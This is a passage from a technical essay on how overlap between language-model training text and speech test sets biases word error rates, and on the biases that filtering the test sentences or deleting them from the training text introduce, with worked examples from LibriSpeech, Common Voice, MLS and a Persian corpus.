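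MinHash splits each book into a set of short pieces, uses a hash function to assign each piece an effectively random number, and keeps the smallest number for each book. If we pool the pieces of two books, each piece is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two books' smallest numbers match only if that piece is in both. The chance of a match therefore equals the number of pieces in both books divided by the number in at least one, which is the usual definition of Jaccard similarity. (Zhang and colleagues' Jaccard overlap divides by the number of runs of words in the test example, since the training text is vastly larger.) Repeating the procedure with many hash functions gives an estimate of the similarity. If 70 out of 100 smallest numbers match, it is about 0.7. The program then groups books with many matching numbers and compares only the likely pairs.

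Tseng and colleagues checked candidate pairs by hand and found that pairs above 0.7 were copies of the same book and pairs below it were not. They then counted every utterance from a copied book as shared. This overcounts a little because editions can differ in detail, as when one copy has "in coloured silks" and the other has "in silks". Such a small difference probably hardly matters for an LLM, but it would remove a few of the matching runs for an n-gram model. The search also covered only the Gutenberg part of the Pile, so any copies elsewhere in the Pile would add to the total.

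For Common Voice, they searched Wikipedia for articles containing each transcript word for word, then checked whether the Pile had an article with the same title. They warn that this count may be too low, since they could not search efficiently for prompts whose wording differs slightly from Wikipedia's, such as "For over one hundred" against "For more than one hundred". Prompts from sources other than Wikipedia also count as unshared, even if the Pile contains them. The count could also be slightly too high in some cases, because Wikipedia articles change and the Pile's older copy may lack a sentence that the current version has.

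The two percentages are therefore not quite comparable, because one is based on near-copies of whole books and the other on exact matches of single sentences. They show that both of these popular tests overlap heavily with training text, but they don't measure error rates, so a test with 62% overlap could have a large bias or almost none.

### An n-gram model that nobody checked

*What shall we do with an hour of data?* (Tyers and Meyer, 2021) illustrates why an overlap count is useful. It describes recognisers for 31 of the smaller languages in Common Voice, each with an n-gram model trained on the transcripts of the Common Voice training and development sets and on text from Wikipedia and OPUS, a collection that includes film subtitles and TED talks. The additional text lowered WER on the official test sets by 35.7% on average. Basque improved most, from 68.69% to 20.64%, which Tyers and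 Meyer noted was a large improvement for a fairly small language model.

They divided Wikipedia into sentences, standardised the character encoding and converted the text to each recogniser's alphabet. None of the steps they describe would have kept the test prompts out of the Wikipedia text. The transcripts contained no test sentences, since the official splits share none.

The report doesn't show how much of the 35.7% came from overlap. The Basque recogniser also had more training recordings than almost any of the others, and it got only about 16% of characters wrong even without a language model. Many of its wrong words were probably nearly right, which are the errors a language model can most easily correct. So there are good reasons to expect a large gain in Basque even without overlap.

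### What the Whisper experiments found

De Zuazo and colleagues returned to Basque four years later, using some of the same text-processing tools, and this time they measured the overlap. They searched for the sentences of 12 test sets in the training text of each language's n-gram model and LLM. The table shows their overlap figures beside the average reduction in WER across the seven sizes of Whisper they tested. A negative reduction means that the language model increased WER.

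| Test set | In n-gram text | WER cut by n-gram model | In LLM text | WER cut by LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque, Common Voice | 79.82% | 47% | 36.34% | 18% |
| Galician, Common Voice | 79.04% | 37% | 36.40% | 5% |
| Spanish, Common Voice | 77.09% | 21% | 83.87% | 6% |
| Basque, AhoMyTTS | 13.39% | 27% | 11.19% | 17% |
| Catalan, Common Voice | 7.39% | 8% | 17.53% | 4% |
| Galician, OpenSLR-77 | 0.88% | 17% | 0.81% | 6% |
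| Catalan, OpenSLR-69 | 0.33% | 15% | 0.92% | 7% |
| Basque, OpenSLR-76 | 0.25% | 21% | 0.27% | 13% |
| Galician, FLEURS | 0.00% | 4% | 0.00% | 5% |
| Catalan, FLEURS | 0.00% | 7% | 0.00% | 6% |
| Spanish, FLEURS | 0.00% | 1% | 0.00% | 2% |
| Spanish, audiobooks (MLS) | 0.00% | −4% | 4.23% | 7% |

Filtering explains the Spanish audiobook row. Most of the Spanish n-gram text came from the same project as the recordings, and that project kept the test books out. According to *MLS* (2020), the paper that introduced it, the project removed every book whose title matched the title of a development or test book or differed from it by one word. It also indexed the five-word runs in the development and test books to look for further overlap. The LLM's training text was not filtered this way, and it contains 4% of the test sentences.

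For the n-gram model, average gain tends to rise with overlap, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 across the 12 test sets. But the sets with the most overlap all come from Common Voice, which the team had also used to adapt Whisper and tune the language-model weight.

#### Where overlap cannot be the explanation

Some of the gains are too large for overlap to explain. Overlap can remove only the errors that the recogniser makes on shared sentences. If those sentences contain an average number of errors, a test set with 13% overlap can lose at most about 13% of its errors this way.

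In several rows, too few sentences were shared to explain most of the gain. On the Basque OpenSLR-76 recordings, the n-gram model cut WER by 21%, although only 0.25% of the sentences were shared. Nearly all of that reduction must be real, unless the training text contained many near-copies that exact matching missed.

The evidence from AhoMyTTS, another Basque set, is less clear. De Zuazo and colleagues chose it partly as a control because its sentences are not publicly available, but 13% of them (79 sentences from 590 recordings) appeared in the n-gram text. The set also showed the largest gain outside Common Voice, a 34% cut in error rate for the medium-sized Whisper model. The paper's text attributes this figure to FLEURS, a set of recordings from Google, but its results include no Basque FLEURS test and list the 34% under AhoMyTTS. Overlap could account for at most about 13 of the 34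 percentage points. The rest is probably real help from the language model.

So there are good grounds for trusting the reported gains outside Common Voice. The same argument does not apply to the largest gain from a language model, a 51% reduction in WER on Basque Common Voice, because 80% of those test sentences were in the n-gram model's training text. That much overlap could in principle explain the whole reduction.

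#### Where it might be

The comparison between the two Basque test sets suggests that shared text explains part of the improvement. The n-gram model cut WER by 47% on Common Voice and by 21% on OpenSLR-76, but the difference looks smaller in absolute terms. For the newest large Whisper model, WER fell from 10.52% to 5.15% on Common Voice (5.4 points) and from 19.14% to 14.83% on OpenSLR-76 (4.3 points). The recogniser, which the team had adapted to Common Voice, started with far fewer errors there, so a similar drop in points was a larger percentage reduction.

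Adapting Whisper to Common Voice does not explain why the n-gram model helped so much on the Spanish Common Voice test. When De Zuazo and colleagues added the n-gram model to the original Whisper models, without that adaptation, it again cut WER by 21% on average. On the Spanish audiobooks, the same addition raised WER by 28% on average, and from 4.62% to 7.54% for the medium-sized model.

Catalan is the most useful comparison, because it has the same complications as Spanish but little overlap. For both languages, the team adapted Whisper to Common Voice and tuned the language model's weight on it. Without the language model, the recognisers were about equally good in the two languages. For example, the second version of the large model had a WER of 4.52% on the Catalan test and 4.43% on the Spanish one. Adding the n-gram model cut WER by 8% in Catalan, where 7% of the sentences were shared,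 and by 21% in Spanish, where 77% were. A weaker Catalan n-gram model does not seem to explain the difference, because on FLEURS, which has no overlap in either language, the Catalan model cut WER by 7% and the Spanish one by 1%.

This is what one would expect if overlap inflated the Spanish result, but differences in style between the sentences could also contribute. De Zuazo and colleagues supplemented their n-gram text with Wikipedia where needed, and many Common Voice prompts come from Wikipedia. A model trained on Wikipedia should predict even unseen Wikipedia sentences well, and that benefit would carry over to new speech of the same kind. The Catalan prompts, which came partly from authors and publishers, would benefit less. Separating the two effects would take a second n-gram model trained on the same text without the test sentences, which the team did not train.

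#### The LLM's gains

The LLM's gains do not follow the overlap. The rank correlation between the two over the same 12 test sets is about 0.2. The Spanish LLM's training text contained 84% of the Common Voice test sentences, and the LLM cut WER on them by 6%. On the Spanish audiobooks, with 4% overlap, it cut WER by 7%. The language mattered more than the overlap. In Basque the LLM cut WER by 13% to 18% on all three test sets, although their overlap ranged from 0.27% to 36%.

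The overlap figures for the LLMs are less certain than those for the n-gram models. The text behind the Catalan and Spanish LLM is not public, so de Zuazo and colleagues had to reconstruct it from its published components, and they recovered about 98% of the Spanish part. More importantly, the Basque LLM was built on Llama 2 and the Catalan and Spanish one on BLOOM, and the overlap count does not include the text those earlier models were trained on. BLOOM was trained on ROOTS, which Tseng and colleagues list among the collections that contain Wikipedia sentences. The true overlap may therefore be higher than the table suggests, even for the sets that show almost none.

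The test is also weak because the team used an indirect score from the LLM. A recogniser that scored the transcript's own words might respond more strongly to overlap. Still, the result agrees with the small changes in WER that Tseng and colleagues found when they trained LLMs with and without the test books.

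## What bias appears when shared sentences are dropped from the test set?

A simple remedy for overlap is to score only the test sentences that are absent from the language model's training text. This removes the downward bias in WER that overlap causes, but the remaining sentences are not a random sample of the test set. If the shared sentences were easier than average, the remaining ones are harder than the speech the test is meant to represent, and the measured WER is too high.

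### Why shared sentences differ from the rest

A sentence's wording and source affect both how likely it is to be in the training text and how hard it is to recognise.

Matching whole sentences tends to remove short, formulaic ones. "Could you say that again" may well turn up in a few million lines of film subtitles, while a 20-word sentence about a particular bridge will probably turn up only if the training text includes its source. A language model predicts stock phrases fairly well even if it hasn't seen the exact sentence, so a recogniser often gets them right. Some of these matches are chance overlaps, which should count towards the error rate being estimated. Filtering by binary overlap tends to remove long sentences instead.

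Dropping shared sentences can also remove most of one source from the test set. Of the 210 books behind LibriSpeech's evaluation sets, Tseng and colleagues found 82 that were not in the Pile. Filtering against the Pile would remove the other 128 books entirely, along with their style and many of the speakers who read them aloud. Dropping the 77% of Spanish Common Voice sentences that appear in de Zuazo and colleagues' n-gram training text would probably leave few Wikipedia sentences, so the score would mostly measure how well the recogniser handles text from other sources.

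### A case where filtering makes the estimate worse

Suppose that all the sentences in a test have the same length and that 30% of them also appear in the language model's training text. Suppose also that, with a language model trained independently of the test, the recogniser would have a WER of 6% on these shared sentences and 12% on the others, or 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 12 = 10.2% overall. If the overlap cuts the WER on the shared sentences to 2%, the full test gives 9.0%, which is 1.2 points too low. Dropping the shared sentences gives 12%, which is 1.8 points too high.

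Filtering is the better choice if the shared sentences are nearly as hard as the others and sharing lowers their WER more. In the second column below, the WER on the shared sentences would be 10% without sharing, and sharing cuts it to 4%.

| | Shared sentences much easier | Shared sentences slightly easier |
|---|---|---|
| Honest WER, shared sentences | 6% | 10% |
| Measured WER, shared sentences | 2% | 4% |
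| WER, other sentences | 12% | 12% |
| Honest total | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| Full test | 9.0% (1.2 too low) | 9.6% (1.8 too low) |
| Filtered test | 12.0% (1.8 too high) | 12.0% (0.6 too high) |

In general, if s is the shared sentences' share of the words in the test,

error of the full test = −s × (honest WER on shared sentences − measured WER on shared sentences)

error of the filtered test = s × (WER on other sentences − honest WER on shared sentences)

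Filtering gives the smaller error when the difference in difficulty between shared and unshared sentences is smaller than the effect of sharing. The amount of overlap, s, multiplies the errors with and without filtering, so it affects their size but not which is larger. Because s is a share of words, not sentences, both errors are smaller when the shared sentences are short. If the shared sentences make up 30% of the test set and average five words while the others average ten, they contain only about 18% of the words.

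Developers can measure the WER on each group, but not the honest WER on the shared sentences. If the measured WER is lower on the shared sentences than on the rest, filtering gives a better estimate when the honest WER on the shared sentences is above the midpoint between the two measured figures. In the first column, the midpoint is 7% and the honest WER is 6%, so the full test is more accurate. In the second, the midpoint is 8% and the honest WER is 10%, so the filtered test is more accurate.

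The full test set is probably the better choice for many recognisers that use an LLM. Sharing sentences between the training text and the test set barely changed the error rate in Tseng and colleagues' experiments, so even a small difference in difficulty between the full and filtered test sets could outweigh the effect of sharing. Filtering is more attractive for n-gram models, which can gain much more from shared sentences.

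The difference between the full and filtered scores combines the benefit of sharing with the difference in difficulty between the two test sets. In the first column, sharing accounts for 1.2 of the 3.0 points and difficulty for 1.8. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, call this kind of difference on text benchmarks the "estimated performance gain". They note that it shows only a correlation, since nobody trains a second model without the shared material.

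Filtering also widens the confidence interval because it leaves less test speech. The interval's width is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the amount of speech, so keeping 70% of the test set makes it about 1.2 times as wide (1/√0.7), and ±0.5 points becomes about ±0.6. If the remaining sentences are otherwise similar, dropping the 62% of LibriSpeech utterances whose text is in the Pile would make the interval 1.6 times as wide, and dropping the 80% of Basque Common Voice sentences found in the n-gram training text would more than double it. Collecting more unshared sentences of the same kind would narrow the interval again, but it would still be centered near 12% rather than 10.2%.

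### LibriSpeech: more predictable, but not clearly easier

Tseng and colleagues found the selection effect while looking for signs that LLMs had memorised LibriSpeech sentences. They used Pythia, a family of open LLMs trained on the Pile, and compared its perplexity on LibriSpeech sentences that were in the Pile with that on sentences that were not. The shared sentences had slightly lower perplexity, as one would expect if the models had memorised them.

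But the shared sentences could simply have been more predictable English. To check, Tseng and colleagues trained n-gram models on LibriSpeech's language-modelling text, which excludes the books in the evaluation sets. They split the text into Pythia's word pieces so that the perplexities would be comparable. The n-gram models were trained on neither group of sentences, but they also gave the shared ones lower perplexity. The team concluded that comparing the two groups under a pretrained LLM cannot show the effect of contamination.

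The text left after filtering would therefore be only slightly harder to predict, since the two groups' perplexities were very similar. It would not necessarily be harder to recognise. The team's later experiments happen to provide a check, because they used recognisers built around LLMs that the team had trained without the 82 books missing from the Pile. The table shows the WER of the recogniser with their largest LLM, averaged over five runs. Filtering against the Pile would keep only the sentences in the last column.

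| Evaluation set | Sentences from the 128 books in the Pile | Sentences from the 82 other books |
|---|---|---|
| dev-clean | 3.28% | 3.59% |
| dev-other | 7.39% | 6.51% |
| test-clean | 3.96% | 3.94% |
| test-other | 6.88% | 6.85% |

About 62% of each set is shared, and filtering out those sentences would raise the WER by about 0.2 points on dev-clean, lower it by about half a point on dev-other, and hardly change it on the two test sets. Filtering therefore shows no consistent pessimistic bias here, even though the sentences from the 82 books were less predictable to the recogniser, given the audio, in all four sets. Differences in readers' voices and recording conditions also affect difficulty and can outweigh a small difference in the text.

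These LLMs trained on about a tenth as much text as the Pile contains, and that text may have included a few of the 128 books. If so, the numbers in the first column are too low, though probably not by much.

### Spoken questions: the removed ones were easy

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FlexiSLM*, filtered a test and reported the scores before and after. FlexiSLM is a spoken language model that answers spoken questions in speech. Another LLM scored the quality of its answers, so higher is better, but the selection problem is the same as for WER.

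In the SD-QA test set, 201 of the 553 questions (36%) appeared word for word inside a question or instruction in FlexiSLM's training data, as did 60 of the 300 (20%) in Llama Questions. In the six other test sets, the share was 1.5% or less. The matches were mainly short factual questions, such as "What is the capital of Morocco?", which occur in many public collections.

Li and colleagues then removed the matching questions and rescored six settings of FlexiSLM and six other systems. The overall score fell by 0.4 to 1.9 points out of 100 for all twelve, and the ranking did not change. They think the scores fell because the removed questions were common factual ones that were easy for the systems.

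The other six systems' results support this explanation. Removing 36% of the SD-QA questions lowered their scores by 4 points on average, so they must have scored about 11 points higher on the removed questions than on the rest (4 divided by 0.36). These systems had not trained on FlexiSLM's data, though their own training data may have contained the same questions.

FlexiSLM's scores on SD-QA fell by about 9 points on average, which implies that it scored about 24 points higher on the removed questions than on the rest. This gap is about 13 points larger than the other systems', as one would expect if training on the questions had helped FlexiSLM, although its strengths and weaknesses may also differ from theirs. On Llama Questions the drops were more similar, at 3.3 points for FlexiSLM and 2.3 for the others. The lower scores probably reflect both the removal of easy questions and the loss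 of some benefit from overlap, since easy questions alone do not explain the SD-QA result well.

The unchanged ranking is also less reassuring because filtering cut FlexiSLM's lead over Qwen2.5-Omni, a system of similar size, from 1.0 point to 0.2 points at one of FlexiSLM's lower-compute settings.

Li and colleagues scored every system on the same reduced sets, which is the right way to compare them. If each team dropped only the sentences in its own training data, the test sets would differ in difficulty. But they chose which questions to remove based on FlexiSLM's data, so the other systems may have trained on some of the remaining questions.

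### When the remaining sentences are easier

Shared sentences can also be harder than the rest. Dropping them then makes the test easier, and the filtered WER comes out too low.

In *Neyshekar*, a collection of Persian recordings (Amirivojdan, Nadiri and colleagues, 2026), no speaker appears in both the training and test sets, but 64% of the test clips use a sentence that someone also reads in the training set. The team therefore released a subset of 777 test clips, out of 2,149, whose sentences are absent from the training set. The overlap here is with the training recordings, not with a language model's text, but the effect of filtering on the test's difficulty is the same kind of problem.

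| Recogniser | WER, full test | WER, 777 unshared clips | Full divided by unshared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3, as released | 19.89% | 18.67% | 1.07 |
| MMS, as released | 23.09% | 21.73% | 1.06 |
| Whisper small, trained on Common Voice | 27.02% | 24.96% | 1.08 |
| XLS-R, trained on Common Voice | 45.14% | 44.18% | 1.02 |
| Whisper small, trained on Neyshekar | 17.56% | 15.85% | 1.11 |
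| XLS-R, trained on Neyshekar | 33.59% | 32.45% | 1.04 |

Every recogniser did better on the unshared clips, including the four that had not trained on Neyshekar. Overlap with the Neyshekar training set cannot explain those four recognisers' results, so the unshared clips must be easier for them, whether because of the sentences, the voices or the recordings. Amirivojdan and colleagues warn against concluding that the sentences themselves are easier, because the clips also differ in formality, length and vocabulary. Length may matter, since Whisper small trained on Neyshekar had a WER of 19.3% on clips shorter than four seconds and 13.6% on clips longer than ten. If people mostly repeated the short sentences, removing them would lower the WER.

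The same bias could appear in Common Voice, since its Wikipedia sentences contain many foreign names and technical terms. If these sentences are harder to recognise than the other prompts, removing the ones shared with the training text would make the estimated word error rate too low.

When the shared sentences are harder than the rest, the full and filtered tests can both underestimate WER and give the same score. Suppose that, without overlap, WER would be 16% on the 30% of sentences that are shared and 12% on the others, and that overlap lowers the 16% to 12%. Both tests then give 12%, while the WER without overlap would be 13.2% on the full test. An unchanged score after filtering therefore doesn't prove that overlap had no effect. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, mentions the same possibility for its text benchmarks but considers it unlikely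 because many of the scores barely changed.

Filtering can also miss overlap that is less obvious than an exact copy. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) found that 28.8% of the test images in a popular data set of brain tumour scans had a near-identical twin in the training set. Removing all 460 of them changed the accuracy of nine kinds of neural network by only about 0.009 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But 95.5% of the test images traceable to a patient came from someone who also had images in the training set, and a search for duplicates cannot detect that kind of overlap. In speech, exact matching likewise leaves near-copies of training sentences and sentences from the same articles in the test set, which can still lower the WER.

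### Reweighting the sentences that remain

If developers know what makes the remaining sentences harder, they can correct for it. They usually sort all the test sentences into classes, measure the WER of the unshared sentences in each class, and weight each result by the class's share of words in the full test.

In the 10.2% example, suppose that there are easy sentences with an honest WER of 5% and hard ones with 15%.

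| Class | Honest WER | Share of the shared sentences | Share of the other sentences | Share of the full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 90% | 30% | 48% |
| Hard | 15% | 10% | 70% | 52% |

The unshared sentences alone give a word error rate of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 15 = 12%. Weighting the easy and hard sentences by their proportions in the full test gives 0.48 × 5 + 0.52 × 15 = 10.2%, which is a fair estimate of the total. The calculation doesn't use the recogniser's results on shared sentences, so the benefit of sharing cannot affect it. However, it counts each easy sentence 1.6 times and each hard one about 0.74 times, which usually widens the confidence interval a little more.

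Reweighting is exact only if shared and unshared sentences in the same class are equally hard. If the shared easy sentences had an unbiased WER of 4% instead of 5%, the unbiased total would be about 9.9%. Reweighting would still give 10.2%, which is 0.3 points too high, while the plain filtered score of 12% would be 2.1 points too high.

Developers therefore need a measure of difficulty that sharing has not affected. The perplexity of the language model under test would be a bad choice, because it is lower on shared sentences partly because the model has seen them. Tseng and colleagues' n-gram models avoid this problem, but their recogniser results show that lower perplexity need not mean fewer errors. Length, source and recording conditions also help to sort sentences by difficulty. The recogniser's own WER without the language model is probably better still, provided the recogniser has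 not trained on the test sentences either.

#### Using another recogniser as a control

Developers can also estimate the full-test WER without defining classes, by running a second recogniser that has had no contact with the shared sentences. Suppose this control has a WER of 15.3% on the full test and 18% on the unshared sentences, a ratio of 0.85. If the first recogniser has a WER of 12% on the unshared sentences, its estimated WER on the full test without the overlap is 0.85 × 12% = 10.2%. This works if, without the overlap, the ratio between the two WERs would be the same for both recognisers.

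The Persian results show how well this assumption holds. The four recognisers not trained on Neyshekar give ratios between 1.02 and 1.08. Multiplying the Neyshekar-trained Whisper's WER of 15.85% by these ratios predicts a WER between 16.2% and 17.2% on the full test. The measured WER was 17.56%, so there is no sign that repeated sentences lowered it. The team trained this model on only about a third of the corpus, so its training data would have included only some of the repeated sentences. The predictions span a full percentage point, which is as large as many of the effects researchers want to measure.

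The GPT-3 paper used a smaller model as a rough control for one text benchmark. GPT-3's score fell by 3 points after filtering, and the score of a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, fell by a similar amount. The paper suggests that the removed questions were probably easier.

#### What reweighting cannot repair

Reweighting fails if filtering removes every sentence of a particular kind. If every Wikipedia prompt in a Common Voice test is also in the training text, filtering leaves no Wikipedia prompts to reweight. Having only a few left is little better, because each of their errors would count many times. The only solutions are to record new sentences of that kind, or to keep the whole test and delete the shared sentences from the language model's training text, though deleting them introduces another bias.

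## What bias appears when test sentences are deleted from the training text?

Developers can also delete the shared sentences from the language model's training text instead of from the test set, which keeps the test's mix of easy and hard sentences the same. But independently collected training text would contain some test sentences by chance. Filtering removes these too, so the language model predicts them worse than it should, and the measured WER can be too high.

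### How many copies to expect

Suppose that a sentence makes up a fraction f of all the sentences in some kind of text. A collection of N sentences of that kind, gathered without reference to the test, contains on average

expected count = N × f

copies of it. The table uses the size of de Zuazo and colleagues' n-gram training text, 27 million sentences, with three invented frequencies. The last column gives the chance that the collection contains no copy at all, which is e^(−N × f) if copies turn up independently of one another.

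| Sentence | Frequency | Expected count | Chance of no copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | 1 in 10,000 | 2,700 | practically 0 |
| Plain but unusual remark | 1 in 27 million | 1 | 37% |
| Encyclopedia sentence | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0027 | 99.7% |

Deleting every copy of the encyclopedia sentence is right, because an independent collection would almost certainly not contain it. Doing the same to the stock phrase is a mistake, and the error grows with the size of the collection. The language-modelling text that accompanies LibriSpeech has 40,418,260 lines by TensorFlow's count, so an equally common phrase would appear about 4,000 times in it.

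Overlap often adds only one copy of a test sentence to the training text. If the test set and the training text both draw on the same website, the stock phrase may have 2,701 copies instead of 2,700, and the encyclopedia sentence one instead of none. The extra copy hardly changes the probability of the stock phrase, but it can give the words of the encyclopedia sentence a probability of 0.25 or more in a 5-gram model. Deleting all copies corrects the count of the encyclopedia sentence exactly, but it removes 2,701 copies of the stock phrase when only one was extra.

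The right frequency for a test sentence is its frequency in the speech that the recogniser will transcribe. A service that transcribes readings of classic novels would normally use a language model trained on many of those novels, so even a long literary sentence might have an expected count well above zero. In a service for dictated letters, the same sentence's expected count would be close to zero.

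### A handicap on the sentences that count

Deleting common test sentences from the training text does more harm than deleting the same amount of text at random, because it removes the sentences that will be scored. All copies of similar-sounding sentences that are not in the test stay in the training text.

Suppose that 9,000 sentences in the training text begin with "see you". Of these, 2,700 are exactly "see you then", 300 are longer sentences that begin with "see you then", and 2,700 are exactly "see you there". The test set contains "see you then" but not "see you there", so the developers delete every copy of the sentence "see you then" and keep the copies of "see you there".

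| Word after "see you" | Count before | Probability before | Count after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| then | 3,000 | 0.33 | 300 | 0.05 |
| there | 2,700 | 0.30 | 2,700 | 0.43 |
| any other word | 3,300 | 0.37 | 3,300 | 0.52 |

With counts this large, smoothing hardly changes the probabilities. Before the deletion, the language model scored "then" 0.1 nats higher than "there". Afterwards it scores "there" 2.2 nats higher, which is 4.4 points at a language-model weight of 2. If the acoustic score for "then" is higher by less than 4.4 points, the recogniser makes an error it would not have made with the original text.

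N-gram models also predict where a sentence ends, which adds to the handicap. Before the deletion, 2,700 of the 3,000 sentences that began with "see you then" ended there. None of the remaining 300 do, so the model now also gives the correct ending a low probability.

If the test had contained "see you there" instead, the developers would have deleted that sentence, and the model would have been handicapped on it. The training text therefore depends on the test set, as it does when test sentences leak in, but here the dependence biases the estimated error rate upward. If the deletion also catches near copies, the error rate of a language model trained on the filtered text can serve as the upper end of a range around the true error rate.

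If developers also delete their tuning sentences from the training text, the language model will look less useful during tuning than it is, and they will tend to give it a weight that is too low for new speech.

Deletion probably harms LLMs less than n-gram models, since LLMs learn more from sentences that only resemble the deleted ones. Tseng and colleagues found small effects, but their result is only weak evidence for this because they added each test book just once or twice. Removing thousands of copies of an everyday phrase is a larger change.

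The vocabulary can depend on the test set too. *MASRI-HEADSET* (2020), which introduced a collection of Maltese recordings, reports that neither the language model nor the pronunciation dictionary included any of the utterances or words in the test set. The team probably meant that it did not use the test transcripts to build either one, since a recogniser with every test word removed from its dictionary could not have got a single word right. Leaving out the transcripts is sensible, but words like "and" and "the" should stay in the dictionary because other text supplies them.

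### Sentences, runs of words or whole documents

Developers have to decide what counts as a match and how much surrounding text to delete. Deleting too little leaves some of the optimistic bias, while too much removes ordinary language.

#### Exact sentences

Deleting only exact copies removes the least text, but it misses near copies, such as a Wikipedia sentence with "for more than one hundred" where the test has "for over one hundred". Such a copy still helps a 5-gram model, as the earlier ferry sentence illustrates. Exact deletion also keeps the neighbouring sentences, which may contain the same names as the test sentence.

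Differences in cleaning also hide some copies. Synnaeve, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-end ASR*, tried to reproduce the original cleaning of LibriSpeech's language-modelling text with their own tools, but only 88% of the result was identical to the original version. They warn that sentence boundaries and abbreviations can differ. For example, they wrote out "&c" as "et cetera". If developers clean the test and training text differently, an exact search can miss a copied sentence.

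#### Runs of words

Searching for shared runs of words finds near copies, but short runs also match unrelated sentences. Deleting every training sentence that shares a five-word run such as "at the end of the" with the test set would remove a large amount of ordinary English. The 13-token runs that many LLM developers use avoid this but miss short sentences.

LLM developers have added conditions that reduce accidental matches:

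- *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a rule that removes a training document if it contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token runs in any test item. The team chose these settings after testing how many true matches the search found and how many of its matches were false. Dividing by the number of runs in the test item, not in the document, makes it possible to find a short item inside a long document. A 20-token sentence has eight runs, so three must match.
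- *MeditronFO* (2026), about a medical LLM, uses a shared run of eight tokens only to flag a training example. A second step aligns the two texts token by token, which spares examples that share a phrase by accident and still finds light paraphrases.
- *MixtureVitae* (2025) measures overlap after removing common words such as "the" and "of", along with boilerplate like exam instructions. It also ignores any run that occurs in the benchmark's own training set.

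The last of these conditions is closest to the expected-count argument, because a run that also occurs in the benchmark's training set is more likely to be ordinary wording. Speech developers could use the transcripts of their training recordings in the same way, but they would need much shorter runs, because few spoken sentences still have 13 words once common words are removed.

#### Whole documents

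Deleting the whole document that contains a match also removes the near copies and names in the rest of it. That usually means losing one article for an encyclopedia sentence, but it can mean losing an enormous amount of text for everyday speech.

Suppose the training text consists of conversation transcripts of 500 sentences each, and the test contains 50 stock phrases, each of which makes up one in 10,000 sentences. A transcript then contains 500 × 50 / 10,000 = 2.5 of these phrases on average. If they occur independently, only about 8% of transcripts (e^−2.5) contain none. Deleting every transcript that contains a test sentence would therefore remove about 92% of the collection and leave transcripts with unusually few everyday phrases.

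### Removing books from LibriSpeech and Multilingual LibriSpeech

LibriSpeech avoids much of this problem because its test sentences come from identifiable books. The released language-modelling text leaves out the development and test books. OpenSLR's download page, *LibriSpeech language models, vocabulary and G2P models*, describes this text as coming from 14,500 public-domain books.

*MLS*, the Multilingual LibriSpeech paper, reports following LibriSpeech's filtering procedure. After removing books by title, the team removed any remaining book if more than 1% of its five-word sequences also occurred in the development and test books. The comparison left out common words.

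The 1% threshold keeps ordinary language from triggering a removal. The filtered English text has 133 million sentences in 36,866 books, or about 3,600 sentences per book. A stock phrase that occurs once in 10,000 sentences would turn up in about 30% of books of that size, so removing every book with one matching sentence would discard far too many. An average English book has about 65,000 words, so reaching 1% would take hundreds of matching runs. A few Bible quotations would not reach the threshold, but a 5,000-word test story reprinted in a 100,000-word anthology would, even though the anthology has a different title.

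The title rule looks much less careful. If the team applied it as the paper describes, "Emma" and "Ivanhoe" would count as near matches, because changing one word turns one title into the other. A single test book with a one-word title would then remove every other book with a one-word title. This may help explain why filtering removed 10,811 of the 47,677 English books (23%), although the English development and test sets together contain only 31 hours of speech by 84 readers. The paper does not report how many books each step removed.

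Synnaeve and colleagues used a stricter rule for short titles. They wanted to use a recogniser's transcripts of about 54,000 hours of volunteer-read audiobooks from LibriVox as training data, and a language model trained on the same books would have made those transcripts unrealistically good. They removed books with matching identification numbers or titles, then looked for titles that differed in at most 30% of their words, a limit that required titles of up to three words to match exactly. After manually checking about 10,000 possible pairs, they removed 13% of LibriSpeech's language-modelling text. The MLS team removed 23%, despite comparing the text with far fewer recordings.

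#### What the lost books cost

Synnaeve and colleagues also measured how the removal affected a 4-gram model. Perplexity rose from 148.0 to 152.8 on dev-clean and from 136.6 to 140.0 on dev-other. WER on dev-other rose by only 0.05 points. Based on Chen and Goodman's older results, which came from a much weaker recogniser, the expected rise would have been about 0.19 points.

The removed books overlapped with the LibriVox recordings. The books in LibriSpeech's development and test sets were already missing from the text, so the experiment measures the effect of having less text, but not the extra handicap from deleting the scored sentences. The harm from having less text is small when 87% of a large collection remains, so any unnecessary removals from the English MLS text probably did little damage.

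Deleting text matters more when the collection is small. Filtering left the Polish part of MLS with 22 of its 31 books, or fewer than 500,000 words. The resulting language model's vocabulary lacked 13.4% of the words in the Polish development set. Adding a 5-gram model raised WER on the Polish test set from 19.40% to 20.39%, although it lowered WER in the other seven languages. The MLS paper attributes the increase to the missing words. The nine removed books might have supplied some of them, but all 31 books would still have been a very small training text.

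#### Why this works better for books than for conversation

Removing the books that the test sentences come from deletes the extra copy of each sentence but keeps the copies that occur elsewhere by chance. If a character in a test novel says "see you then", the developers remove the novel, but the phrase stays in every other book that contains it. Literary sentences are also long, averaging about 18 words in the English MLS text, so most have an expected count close to zero, and deleting them is the right correction.

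People repeat many short sentences in conversation, and a private telephone call has no published source to remove. The developers can only search for the call's wording, so the stock-phrase problem remains. Book-level removal would adapt better to lectures, interviews and broadcasts, which often have a single transcript that a search can identify.

Even for LibriSpeech, the separation between books is incomplete. *UserLibri* (2022) pairs LibriSpeech's test recordings with text from the same books. The test recordings come from 99 books, and 87 of these also supply training recordings, read by other people. Removing the books from the language-modelling text leaves those recordings and their transcripts in the training set. If developers add the training transcripts to the language model's training text, as Tyers and Meyer did with Common Voice, a character's unusual name can return to that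 text and make the test easier. This may offset some of the pessimistic bias from deletion, but the two effects may not be equal.

### Deletion in recognisers trained on recordings and transcripts

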